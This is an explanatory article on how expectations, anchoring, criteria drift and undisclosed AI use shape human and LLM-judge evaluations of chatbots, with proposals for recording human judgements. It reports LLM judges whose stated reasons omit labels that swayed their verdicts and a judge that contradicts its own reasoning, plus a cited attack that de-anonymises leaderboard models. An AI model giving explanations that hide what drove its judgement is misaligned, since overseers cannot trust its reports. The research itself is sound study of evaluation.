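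| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurately described | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the effect came from underselling, which lowered the intelligence rating by about half a point compared with an accurate description. Overselling raised both ratings slightly, but chance could explain the increases.

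After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings fell, the undersold group's rose, and the accurately described group's fell a little. According to Morabito and colleagues, the gap narrowed but did not close. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work, and the team checked a sample of its scores against human raters. Each step up in the model's capability raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while each step in the description from undersold towards oversold changed it by 0.14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

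The description did affect how people worked. On the acronyms, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. The quality of people's work didn't predict how their impressions of the model changed. Impressions improved among people who said the model had met their expectations and among those who had grown more confident in working with it.

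The finding that the gap persisted is the least secure of these. The paper doesn't report each group's average rating after use, or any test of the gap that remained. It does show that people's ratings changed more when the description was less accurate, but this would also happen if the description's effect had worn off completely. If the description had raised someone's rating by a point, that rating would fall by a point once the effect was gone. The groups also used different models, since nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest. Only the two models in between appeared with all three kinds of description, and just 18 people per description used them.

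The samples are small, with 54 people per group and nine for each pairing of a real model with a described one. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They rely instead on the main effects appearing on both rating scales, which is only partly reassuring because the same 162 people filled in both. A standard correction for the six comparisons of first ratings would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The gap in intelligence ratings between the oversold and undersold groups would still be significant (p = 0.0009), but the gap in usefulness ratings (p = 0.029) would not.

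According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants gave their first ratings before they saw the web page. If so, the page couldn't have caused the initial gap, but the analysis assumes that participants saw the page first. A gap with p = 0.0009 is very unlikely to arise from random assignment alone, so the description of the procedure is probably worded badly.

The effect on first impressions is believable, and a larger project supports it. In two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026, *From Expectation to Evaluation*) found that higher expectations led people to rate suggestions of equal quality more favourably. A team that tells its nurses how advanced the chatbot is should expect somewhat more favourable ratings as a result.

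### Expectations on a leaderboard without names

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, whose data they say measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment didn't include a leaderboard, and the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), already follows their advice to hide the model's identity. According to its *FAQ*, Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote and leaves votes cast after that out of the ranking. A voter can therefore favor an answer because of GPT-5's reputation only if they work out or guess that GPT-5 wrote it.

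Arena's voters compare two answers, whereas Morabito and colleagues' participants each rated a single model. A general belief that chatbots have become brilliant could raise a single rating, but in a comparison it would help both answers about equally and mostly cancel out. An expectation affects the vote only if the voter attaches it to just one of the answers.

This can still happen because regular users see the names after every vote and could learn to recognise a model by its formatting or recurring phrases. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows that an attacker can identify the model behind an anonymous reply with more than 95% accuracy, though an ordinary voter would presumably do far worse. Under the rules set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site tells its community when it adds a public model and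 may show new or leading models more often, so a voter might look out for the newcomer and guess which answer it wrote. Each unreleased model has its own anonymous label, which can also acquire a reputation among voters.

Suppose that 10% of voters recognise one of the two models, and that recognising it makes them 20 percentage points more likely to pick it. Its win rate then rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but an expectation effect of this size could reorder closely matched models without changing the overall ranking much. Morabito and colleagues make a far stronger claim, which is more plausible for customer surveys and the thumbs-up buttons in chatbots, where people know which product they are rating.

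### Context and LLM judges

LLM judges have no careers or politics, but the text around an answer can change their scores as well. Sun and colleagues found that higher expectations raised LLMs' ratings along with people's. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six LLM judges score the same answers twice, once alone and once alongside statements from six named people. The people were fictional, and either all of them gave the correct answer to the question, all gave the same wrong answer, or they split evenly. The researchers analysed the scores with a relative of the severity model, which has an extra term for context:

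tendency to score highly = discrimination × (answer quality − severity) + γ × d

Discrimination is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. When the judge sees the statements, d is 1 if all six people are right, −1 if all are wrong and 0 if they split. γ measures how each judge reacts to the statements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, γ was +0.64 for the model Mistral-7B, so it scored answers higher when the named people were right and lower when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o, had a negative γ and did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B's was practically zero. The answers were identical in both rounds. Opposite reactions cancel in an average, so Guerra and colleagues ask evaluators to report each judge's results separately, along with what each judge saw.

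In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether six LLM judges mention such influences. They put made-up labels on pairs of answers, for example dating one 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. When the judges compared stories, swapping which author was labelled educated and which uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and only 13% of its reasons referred to education. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little or no consistent effect. The judges were all models from 2024 or 2025, and each figure rests on 100 pairs of answers, so the effects may not be the same size in current judges.

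The opposite mismatch also occurred on factual questions, where 46% of the reasons Qwen3-235B gave mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the label barely affected its choices.

### Reasons as evidence

People's explanations have similar gaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings.

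Wu's own experiment used a task that normally produces training data for AI. Fifty online participants picked the better of two chatbot replies, then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One praised a rejected reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star as "specific and accurate", though it was factually wrong.

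This doesn't make the original choices arbitrary. Some participants may have noticed a swap and not bothered to object, and some explanations still described the reply the person had actually picked. Many of the pairs were probably also close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

A stated reason is nevertheless an incomplete record of a judgement, whether a nurse or an LLM judge wrote it. It can omit what decided the verdict and include things that made no difference. Collecting new scores with a model's name removed will reveal more about whether the name affected the scores than asking the raters will. Reasons are still useful because an outsider can compare them with the scores. Expert C's rule about disclaimers, for example, largely explains those 332 scores of 2.

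## Telling a person's judgement from the machine's

The scores of 2 were clearly Expert C's own. It is harder to say whose judgement a score represents when the rater has already seen an LLM judge's verdict.

### What "approved by a human" can mean

Suppose the health-advice company wants to save nursing time. It lets the judge score each answer first, then shows a nurse the answer and the verdict together. The nurse approves the verdict or changes it, and the log records "pass, approved by a human".

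The nurse may have read the answer, decided it was good enough and found that the judge's verdict matched. Or the nurse may have had doubts that would normally have led to a fail, but let the answer through because of the judge's pass, which is anchored agreement. The nurse may also have clicked without reading anything. The log entry is the same in all three cases. The company could truthfully report that nurses approved 98% of the judge's verdicts without anyone knowing how much nursing judgement went into the result.

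Careless rating isn't rare. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and LLMs tell singular from plural "they". The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor quality. They had paid everyone, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from about $41 to $93. Nurses would probably be more conscientious, but a tired nurse with 500 verdicts to approve would also be tempted to be careless.

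*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that requires researchers to state whether reviewers labelled a model's outputs independently, double-checked them, or merely approved or edited them afterwards.

### How far a visible verdict moves people

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured anchoring by comparing people who saw an LLM's suggestions with people who did not. Participants labelled themes in quotes from community conversations rather than scoring AI outputs. In the main experiment, five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 quotes from New York discussions about Covid vaccines and local services, choosing from 20 themes. Some groups also saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

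Without suggestions, the labels that at least three of the five people chose had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. It was still in that range when people were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, but it scored 0.47 against people who worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in one of the assisted sets.

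These people were paying attention to the task. About 12% of answers to the built-in comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. People with suggestions reported more confidence in their work and spent longer on each quote, though the added time may be because they had an extra question to answer. Attention checks and confidence ratings would therefore have missed the anchoring. An agreement statistic could even have made it look like a strength, since raters shown the same suggestions agree more with one another, as Schroeder and colleagues point out.

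The task was subjective and the raters were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for nurses with a firm rubric. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from trained assessors. It evaluates 45 systems that answer questions with citations. Assessors from the US standards agency NIST decided whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. On 22 topics they worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On another 14 topics they saw GPT-4o's label first, and their labels matched it 72% of the time. Chance agreement, estimated from the published label counts, is almost the same in both conditions, so kappa rises from about 0.33 to 0.57.

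The topics differed between the two conditions, and easier topics could explain part of the increase. If the topics were equally hard, at least 16 of every 72 matches depended on seeing the label, but the log doesn't identify which ones. The assessors were evidently still reading, since cases where GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none were about as common with the label visible (6.3%) as without it (5.9%). Agreement rose because less extreme disagreements became rarer.

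Anchored labels may even be more accurate. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors without relying on either label. When the original assessor had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting statements in the middle of a passage.

But a company that uses human labels to correct its judge needs those labels to be independent of the judge, and an anchored label partly reflects the judge's verdict. In the chatbot example, the nurses' labels lowered the score by 12 points. If seeing the judge's verdicts had led the nurses to pass eight more of the calibration answers, the correction would have shrunk to 4 points, and the company would have thought the judge was more accurate than it was.

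### Records that separate the three cases

The most useful record is a judgement that the rater entered before the machine's answer appeared. If the nurse logs "fail", sees the judge's "pass" and then switches, the log contains both marks, so the change is visible. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that enforces this order. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows them the AI's, with the two side by side. The paper demonstrates the tool on a simulated review of one research paper, but doesn't test whether it improves anyone's judgement.

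This safeguard removes most of the time saving, because the nurse has to assess every answer unaided. A company could instead apply it to a random tenth of the answers and compare how often nurses agree with the machine on those and on the rest. The difference would estimate how much seeing the machine's verdicts influences the nurses overall, but the company still couldn't tell whether any particular approval in the other nine-tenths reflected the nurse's own judgement.

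The time spent, the edits made and the response to planted errors give weaker evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to all three. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. A typical screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Work of this kind usually produces training or research data, but the nurses face the same basic task of accepting or rejecting a machine's suggestion.

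The experiment varied three things at random, giving eight groups. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others could move on. Half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then saw the same seven other figures, four of them wrong, and the researchers measured accuracy on these seven.

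Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but it did not differ in a model that controlled for people's characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference, so people who had first seen three wrong suggestions weren't noticeably more watchful.

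Edits show that somebody engaged with an answer, but a lack of edits may only mean that editing was more work than approving. A nurse who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to object will sometimes approve just to avoid the writing. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the machine's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

Review time is useful mainly when it is very short. A 300-word answer takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute, so a nurse who approves it after four seconds can't have read it properly. Longer times are much less informative. In the experiment, people averaged 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, although longer total times were associated with better accuracy in the model with controls. A long interval may also mean that the nurse stepped away.

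Planted errors test the rater more directly. The company could take answers on which a panel of clinicians already agrees, reverse the judge's verdict on ten of them and mix them into the nurse's queue. A nurse who approves everything will miss all ten, which would almost never happen to one who catches 80% of such errors. Ten errors are too few to detect milder anchoring, though. If the company requires the nurse to catch at least eight, one who catches 80% on average will still fall short about a third of the time.

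The kind of error also matters. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to spot. A nurse could likewise catch every planted typo and miss a dangerous drug interaction. Errors are also hard to plant where experts disagree about the right answer, as the psychiatrists did about boundaries.

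Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. The task also favoured scepticism. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. With a judge that is wrong one time in twenty, a sceptic's unnecessary rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors caught.

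The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. The comparison by Schroeder and colleagues is better evidence of that effect.

### Who should do what

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, compares three ways to divide the work between people and the machine. Having a person correct the machine's proposals is fast, but the person may anchor on them. Some teams send people only the cases where the LLM judge has low confidence, which Dietz notes leaves its high-confidence errors unchecked. Some company teams sensibly review a random sample of high-confidence cases as well.

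When people score alone, they can't copy the AI judge, but they get no help from it either. Reducing a long answer to one number is tiring, and even experts overlook details. The number is also hard to interpret afterwards, since a nurse's 2 out of 5 could mean the answer was wrong, incomplete or rude.

Dietz prefers to have people state what matters and let an LLM find it in the outputs. A nurse might decide that an answer about a rash must tell the user to seek emergency help if breathing becomes difficult. The LLM then checks a thousand answers for that advice. The record contains one readable criterion from the nurse and a thousand decisions by the LLM about whether an answer meets it, so an outsider can question each part separately.

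### Dietz's nugget tool, step by step

The criteria in this approach are called nuggets, which are small pieces of information that a good response to a particular question should contain or avoid. Dietz illustrates the tool with a question about avocados and crime in Mexico.

The expert starts by reading responses from several AI systems, in random order and without the systems' names. One response mentions that the avocado industry has attracted criminal groups. The expert highlights that passage and types a note about rising crime due to the fruit's popularity. The expert also marks the point as something a response must have, should have or should avoid, before any LLM has made a suggestion.

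The expert then clicks a button, and an LLM turns the highlight and the note into a single question, in a standard form, about how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording. The LLM may only phrase the expert's point, not add its own.

Next, the tool can show the expert which passages the nugget would match, each with a grade up to 5 for how fully it covers the point. If the wording is so narrow that nothing matches, or so broad that every response does, the expert can revise it before saving.

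Once the set of nuggets is complete, the LLM judge grades every response against each nugget and stores the passage that supports the grade. The tool combines the grades into a score for each system. In a final check, the expert looks at the resulting ranking, switches individual nuggets on and off, and can change how much each category counts.

Every criterion can therefore be traced to something a person did: a highlight, a note, a choice of category or an edit. That is far more informative than "approved by a human". The machine can still influence the person, though. Someone who builds criteria from the systems' responses may overlook a point that all the systems missed, although the free-text notes allow for one. The final check is riskier because an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right could be correcting a mistake or fitting the result to a prior opinion. The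 log should keep the ranking from before each change so that reviewers can inspect the adjustment.

The paper describes a prototype and reports no trial with users, so it has no data on whether experts produce better criteria with the tool, work faster or resist anchoring. The evidence of benefit is indirect. The labelling experiments support asking for the human judgement first, and researchers have used nuggets to evaluate search systems for about two decades, originally with people doing the matching.

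A traceable criterion also doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. The small judge model that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict when they reversed the criterion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a similar failure in a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Under one criterion, any response that asked the user follow-up questions should fail. The judge correctly explained that a response asked such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

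### Criteria drift

Even people who score alone may not apply the same standard throughout. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. As *RubricCraft* (2026) summarises their finding, people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes the criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to the outputs they have seen. For this reason, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering LLM scoring, objects to software that makes users specify all their criteria in advance.

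Suppose that after 40 of the 100 calibration answers, the nurses notice one that gives good advice but buries an emergency warning in its last sentence, and they start failing such answers. Ten of the 100 have this flaw and no other, four among the first 40 and six among the rest. The nurses would have passed 76 answers under their old standard and 66 under the new one. They pass 70, because they apply the new standard only to the last 60 answers. The chatbot's corrected score would be 74% under the old standard and 64% under the new one, but the company publishes 68%.

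The change may well be an improvement, since the nurses have noticed something the rubric's author hadn't. But experience doesn't always improve evaluators' judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over two rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate.

If the record has the date of each label and the rubric version then in force, the company can rescore the first 40 answers or report the two groups separately. If it has only the final rubric, an outsider will assume that the nurses applied it to all 100. The version of the judge's instructions matters too. To imitate a silent change of policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model and scale but told the judge to choose the lower score whenever it was uncertain between two. A person has to write such an instruction, so it is also a human contribution.

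Version numbers won't reveal a change of standard that nobody wrote down. Repeating an item can. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with the same control idea in both. One of the study's corrections was:

corrected second-wave rating = second-wave rating − (control idea's second rating − control idea's first rating)

If a nurse scores the same control answer 4 the first time and 3 the second, the formula adds a point to that nurse's later scores. One control answer is a weak basis for this adjustment, because the nurse may have changed their mind about only that answer, so repeating ten would be safer.

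### Criteria that several people negotiate

A rubric often has more than one author, and its final wording doesn't show whose view prevailed when they disagreed. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on LLM evaluations. One recalled that the team had kept only the requirements it thought the LLM could get right, so a reader of the finished rubric wouldn't know about the ones it dropped.

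MultEval is a web tool that keeps a record of such decisions. A team member privately tests a change to a criterion, attaches an example whose verdict it affects, and submits it as a proposal. Colleagues vote and comment, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The tool keeps each version on a timeline with the author's role. It also suggests a reason for the disagreement, such as unclear wording, missing information or different goals. These reasons are hard to tell apart. When two researchers independently classified 40 invented proposals, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.48 for differences of meaning to −0.09 for differences of taste.

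The researchers tried MultEval with one team of four teaching experts, who used it for half an hour during a video call. The team spent the first ten minutes agreeing on criteria and vocabulary outside the tool. The member who became administrator then accepted the proposals as they came in, later explaining that "there was no review that was necessary at that point". The tool's log would have shown one person approving a series of proposals, although the group had made the real decisions in a discussion the tool didn't capture.

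The team also disagreed about the administrator's role. Some members thought the administrator decided which criteria to include, while the administrator considered the job purely logistical. The four shared a profession and an outlook, and had few disagreements to settle. Chiang and colleagues treat the session as close to a best case, and it doesn't show how the tool would work for a team with real conflicts.

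### When machines settle what the rubric means

A company could skip these negotiations and let an LLM clarify the rubric wherever several LLM judges disagree. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five LLM judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small clauses, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had an LLM rewrite them without seeing any human labels. As a control, the same LLM rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

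On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control edits produced little of this increase. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss is still possible.

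On HealthBench and a set of chat responses, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

Judges can agree more with each other without their judgements getting closer to people's. In an invented example, nurses write a rubric that asks for a "complete" answer, and the judges disagree about whether that includes common side effects. An LLM rewrites the clause to require them. The judges now agree, but the nurses had only meant that an answer should include urgent warnings. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses mean.

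### Raters who use AI without saying so

Anyone who relies on these records assumes that the person at the keyboard did the judging. But a rater can paste the answer into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The log will then record the copied verdict as an independent human judgement, entered before the official judge's verdict appeared.

Most available estimates of crowdworkers' LLM use cover written responses, not scores. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on LLMs to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. The paper also reports its own survey, run from August 2025 to March 2026, of 100 researchers who had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed LLM use, and the figure was 60%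 among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers, not workers, and include only the LLM use that the researchers noticed.

The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44, though both are fallible. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect responses in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the survey's own 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

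A rater who only clicks a number from 1 to 5 leaves no writing style to examine, so undisclosed AI use may be harder to detect in scoring than in writing. It may also be less common, because copying a score saves less effort than copying text.

The effect on an evaluation could be large. Suppose people who work alone agree with the judge on 70% of answers. If 34% of the raters secretly copy from a similar model that agrees with the judge 95% of the time, measured agreement rises to 0.66 × 70% + 0.34 × 95%, or about 79%. The company would overestimate how well its judge matches people.

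Warnings and blocked copy-and-paste can discourage evaluators from using AI but not prevent it. Supervised sessions offer more assurance but cost more. A plain statement about AI use also helps, because it gives readers a specific claim to question. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that its single human rater had AI assistance during 30 practice responses but not for the 105 judgements that counted.

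## What a record of human judgement has to contain

A record of human judgement needs more than a rater's statement about AI use. Suppose a hospital is considering offering the health-advice chatbot to its patients and reads that 68% of the answers were good enough. Before relying on that figure, the hospital would want to know who judged the answers, what the company told the raters, what they saw and in what order, what each rater decided, how the team settled disagreements, and how the judgements contributed to the score.

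### The fields behind the six questions

The record has to cover every evaluator, including whoever chose the questions, wrote the rubric and set the pass mark. It has to give each person's code (such as N1 for the first nurse), role, relevant training and experience, pay, and any ties to the company. The code lets an outsider follow one person's decisions through the data without learning their name.

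The record needs the exact wording of what the company told its evaluators, including anything it said about the chatbot. A summary such as "nurses rated the quality of each answer" could leave out an instruction to fail anything doubtful, and that instruction might lower the pass rate by several points. The rubric can also change partway through the evaluation, so each version needs a date.

A screenshot shows most of what the raters saw, including whether the model's name or a colleague's mark was on the screen. Recording the order of events requires a log, because a screenshot can't show whether the nurse entered a mark before or after the judge's verdict appeared.

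The record of decisions should contain each rater's original mark for every answer, any later change, and the marks of any raters the team dropped. Suppose the company hires a third nurse, then discards that nurse's marks because they differ too often from the other two nurses'. Discarding them may be a sensible response to careless work, but it also automatically raises the agreement statistic. Readers need the reason for the exclusion, and they need the discarded marks to see what difference it made.

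The team should record the rule for resolving disagreements, who applied it and what that person saw. A doctor who sees the judge's verdicts while reading the disputed answers may simply side with the judge.

Finally, the record must include the pass mark, the formula for the score and the labels used to calculate it. These show whether the team used the nurses' labels to correct the judge's pass rate or only to decide that the judge was good enough.

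### Why individual marks must survive aggregation

When several people rate each answer, teams often publish only the majority verdict. Suppose five nurses, instead of two, had scored these answers:

| Answer | Nurses who passed it | Nurses who failed it | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a mild rash | 5 | 0 | Pass |
| Advice on chest pain after exercise | 3 | 2 | Pass |

The two answers look the same in a file of majority verdicts, but the chest-pain verdict is much less secure. If 60% of all suitable nurses would pass the chest-pain answer, a new panel of five would fail it by majority about 32% of the time. If 95% would pass the rash answer, a new panel would fail it only about 0.1% of the time. If two fails were enough to fail an answer, the chest-pain verdict would change but the rash verdict would not.

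Publishing the vote counts helps, but it doesn't show who cast each vote. Suppose the five nurses all pass 50 of 100 answers, all fail 30, and pass the other 20 by three votes to two. The pass rate is 70%. The 40 dissenting votes might be spread evenly, with eight from each nurse, which would suggest that those 20 answers are hard to judge. Or the same two nurses might have cast all 40, because they fail any answer that doesn't say when to call an ambulance. In that case, replacing one of the other three nurses with someone who shares their view would cut the pass rate to 50%. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so an outsider needs the marks labelled by rater to distinguish them.

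Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) warn in *CrowdWorkSheets* that majority voting can exclude the perspectives of annotators in the minority. Munir and colleagues go further and criticise statistical methods that treat differences in perspective as error. Both groups write mainly about labels for training AI, but a majority vote discards the same information in an evaluation.

Some disagreement is error. If a team treated every dissenting mark as a valuable perspective, crowdworkers who click at random would influence the score. Teams therefore have reason to be careful with dissent, but also to keep the individual marks, because nobody can tell careless raters from principled ones once only the majority verdict remains.

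### What documentation schemes ask about people

Researchers have designed several forms for recording this kind of information. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a standard description for language datasets, which in its current version covers the people who labelled them. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, has 25 questions about crowdsourced labels. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced HEDS, a form for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. HEDS is therefore the closest of the three to a record for hybrid evaluation.

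Two newer schemes also cover LLM judges. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card for evaluations of AI systems that people use through an interface. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets out 45 questions for teams that use LLM judges.

| Scheme | Questions about the people | Questions about their judgements | Use or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements, version 3 (2024) | Age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages and training of annotators and guideline writers | Guidelines, annotation process, agreement figures | Earlier version revised after a 2020 workshop |
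| CrowdWorkSheets (2022) | Perspectives the team sought or screened out, group demographics, pay | Exact instructions, patterns of disagreement, how individual responses relate to final labels | Invented case study |
| HEDS 3.0 (2025) | Number, expertise, pay, recruitment, training, links to the researchers | Exact wording, what raters saw, exclusions, agreement, how responses became scores | Several rounds of reproduction studies |
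| SPHERE (2025) | Whether they are experts or intended users | Checks on reliability and validity | Two case studies with two people each |
| LLJ Cards (2026) | Background of the team using the judge, whose values the criteria embed | Whether people are in the loop, non-aggregated results | No user trial in the main text |

Data statements have two features worth copying. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They ask teams to describe the people who wrote the guidelines as well as those who applied them, and to say when information is missing, so that a reader can distinguish "nobody asked the nurses about their training" from "the nurses had none". Where a machine produced the labels, they also ask for demographic information about its training data as far as possible, but few users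 of a commercial LLM judge could supply it.

HEDS has had the most practical use. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) reports on a 2021 shared task in which research groups repeated earlier human evaluations. Both the participants and the original researchers filled in the form. They found it mostly straightforward, though it took considerable effort and some struggled with questions such as the one about statistical power. The organisers could then compare each original study with its repetition field by field.

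The 2022 version has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality the raters judge. The study in which three psychiatrists scored chatbot replies on eight qualities would need 29 + 8 × 17 = 165 answers. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), the newest version, splits one broad question about the kind of evaluator into four, on expertise, payment, acquaintance with the researchers, and whether any researchers were raters. The last two matter because a rater who works with the researchers may have heard which system they hope will win.

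SPHERE is much quicker to read but less detailed. Its example card, for a tool for journalists, describes the evaluators as 12 professional journalists, all English speakers based in the United States, who were paid $30 for sessions of up to an hour. This gives a fair idea of who judged the tool, but the card doesn't include the instructions they received or any individual ratings.

Ma and colleagues tested the card on two kinds of task. Two researchers used it to reconsider the evaluations in their own earlier papers, and both then proposed longer trials in real use. Two PhD students wrote plans for repeating somebody else's evaluation, first from the paper alone and then with its card. One student's first plan missed the automated evaluation and a case study, but the second plan included them. However, the students had already worked through the paper before they saw the card, so their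 second plans might have improved anyway. The test suggests that a card helps people understand an evaluation's design, but Ma and colleagues didn't ask the participants to check any of the judgements.

### Background and values in LLJ Cards

Question 9 of LLJ Cards is about the background of the "LLJ users", the people who use the LLM judge. Chehbouni and colleagues want the whole research team to disclose its training and education, and perhaps nationality, race, gender and class. They cite studies in which annotators' backgrounds affected their labels. In one, annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who weren't.

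That evidence is about raters, but the question is about the team. In the chatbot example, the company could answer by describing the engineers who ran the judge, without mentioning the two nurses whose labels lowered the score by 12 points. A conscientious team might describe the nurses under a later question on how it evaluated the judge, but that question doesn't prompt it to. The gap is odd because Chehbouni and colleagues criticise evaluations that omit annotators' demographics.

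Asking about the team is still reasonable, since its members choose the criteria and the pass mark. But a reader may learn very little about those choices from a list of degrees and nationalities. In the research on value profiles, demographic details generally predicted individual ratings poorly, except on opinion questions. A reader would probably learn more from knowing whether the person who set the pass mark also had to meet a launch date.

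Question 18, about whose values the criteria embed, is important, but a company could truthfully answer "those of our clinical experts", which would fit almost any medical rubric. The three psychiatrists were all clinical experts, and they had incompatible ideas about what a chatbot should disclose.

A better entry would connect the value to a particular decision, such as "The rubric fails needless emergency referrals. The doctor proposed this and N1 agreed, but N2 would have allowed them." The hospital could then find the answers that failed only for this reason, count them as passes, and see how much the score changes.

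Question 26, on whether the team changed the criteria after tuning the judge, is also valuable here. One practitioner told the MultEval researchers about a team that kept only the requirements it thought an LLM could get right. To answer this question, that team would have had to disclose what it did.

### A record for the health-advice chatbot

A compact record for the example could look like this:

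| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 68% of answers pass (95% interval 60% to 76%) |
| Sample | 1,100 answers to questions from the chatbot's logs, with a random 100 as the calibration set |
| Raters | N1: nurse, ten years in an emergency department, outside contractor. N2: nurse, six years in general practice, company employee. Both paid by the hour |
| Other evaluators | D1: doctor, wrote the rubric and settled disagreements. A1: analyst, wrote the judge's instructions and chose the formula. M1: product manager, set the pass mark at 4 out of 5 |
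| Instructions | Full rubric and judge's instructions attached. The nurses knew that a chatbot wrote the answers, but not which model it used |
| What raters saw | Question and answer only, in the same random order for both nurses. Each nurse worked alone and never saw the judge's scores. Both state that they used no AI tools |
| Decisions | File with each nurse's score from 1 to 5 and the judge's scores for all 1,100 answers. Both nurses passed 62 answers and both failed 26. N1 alone passed 7, and N2 alone passed 5. Kappa 0.72 |
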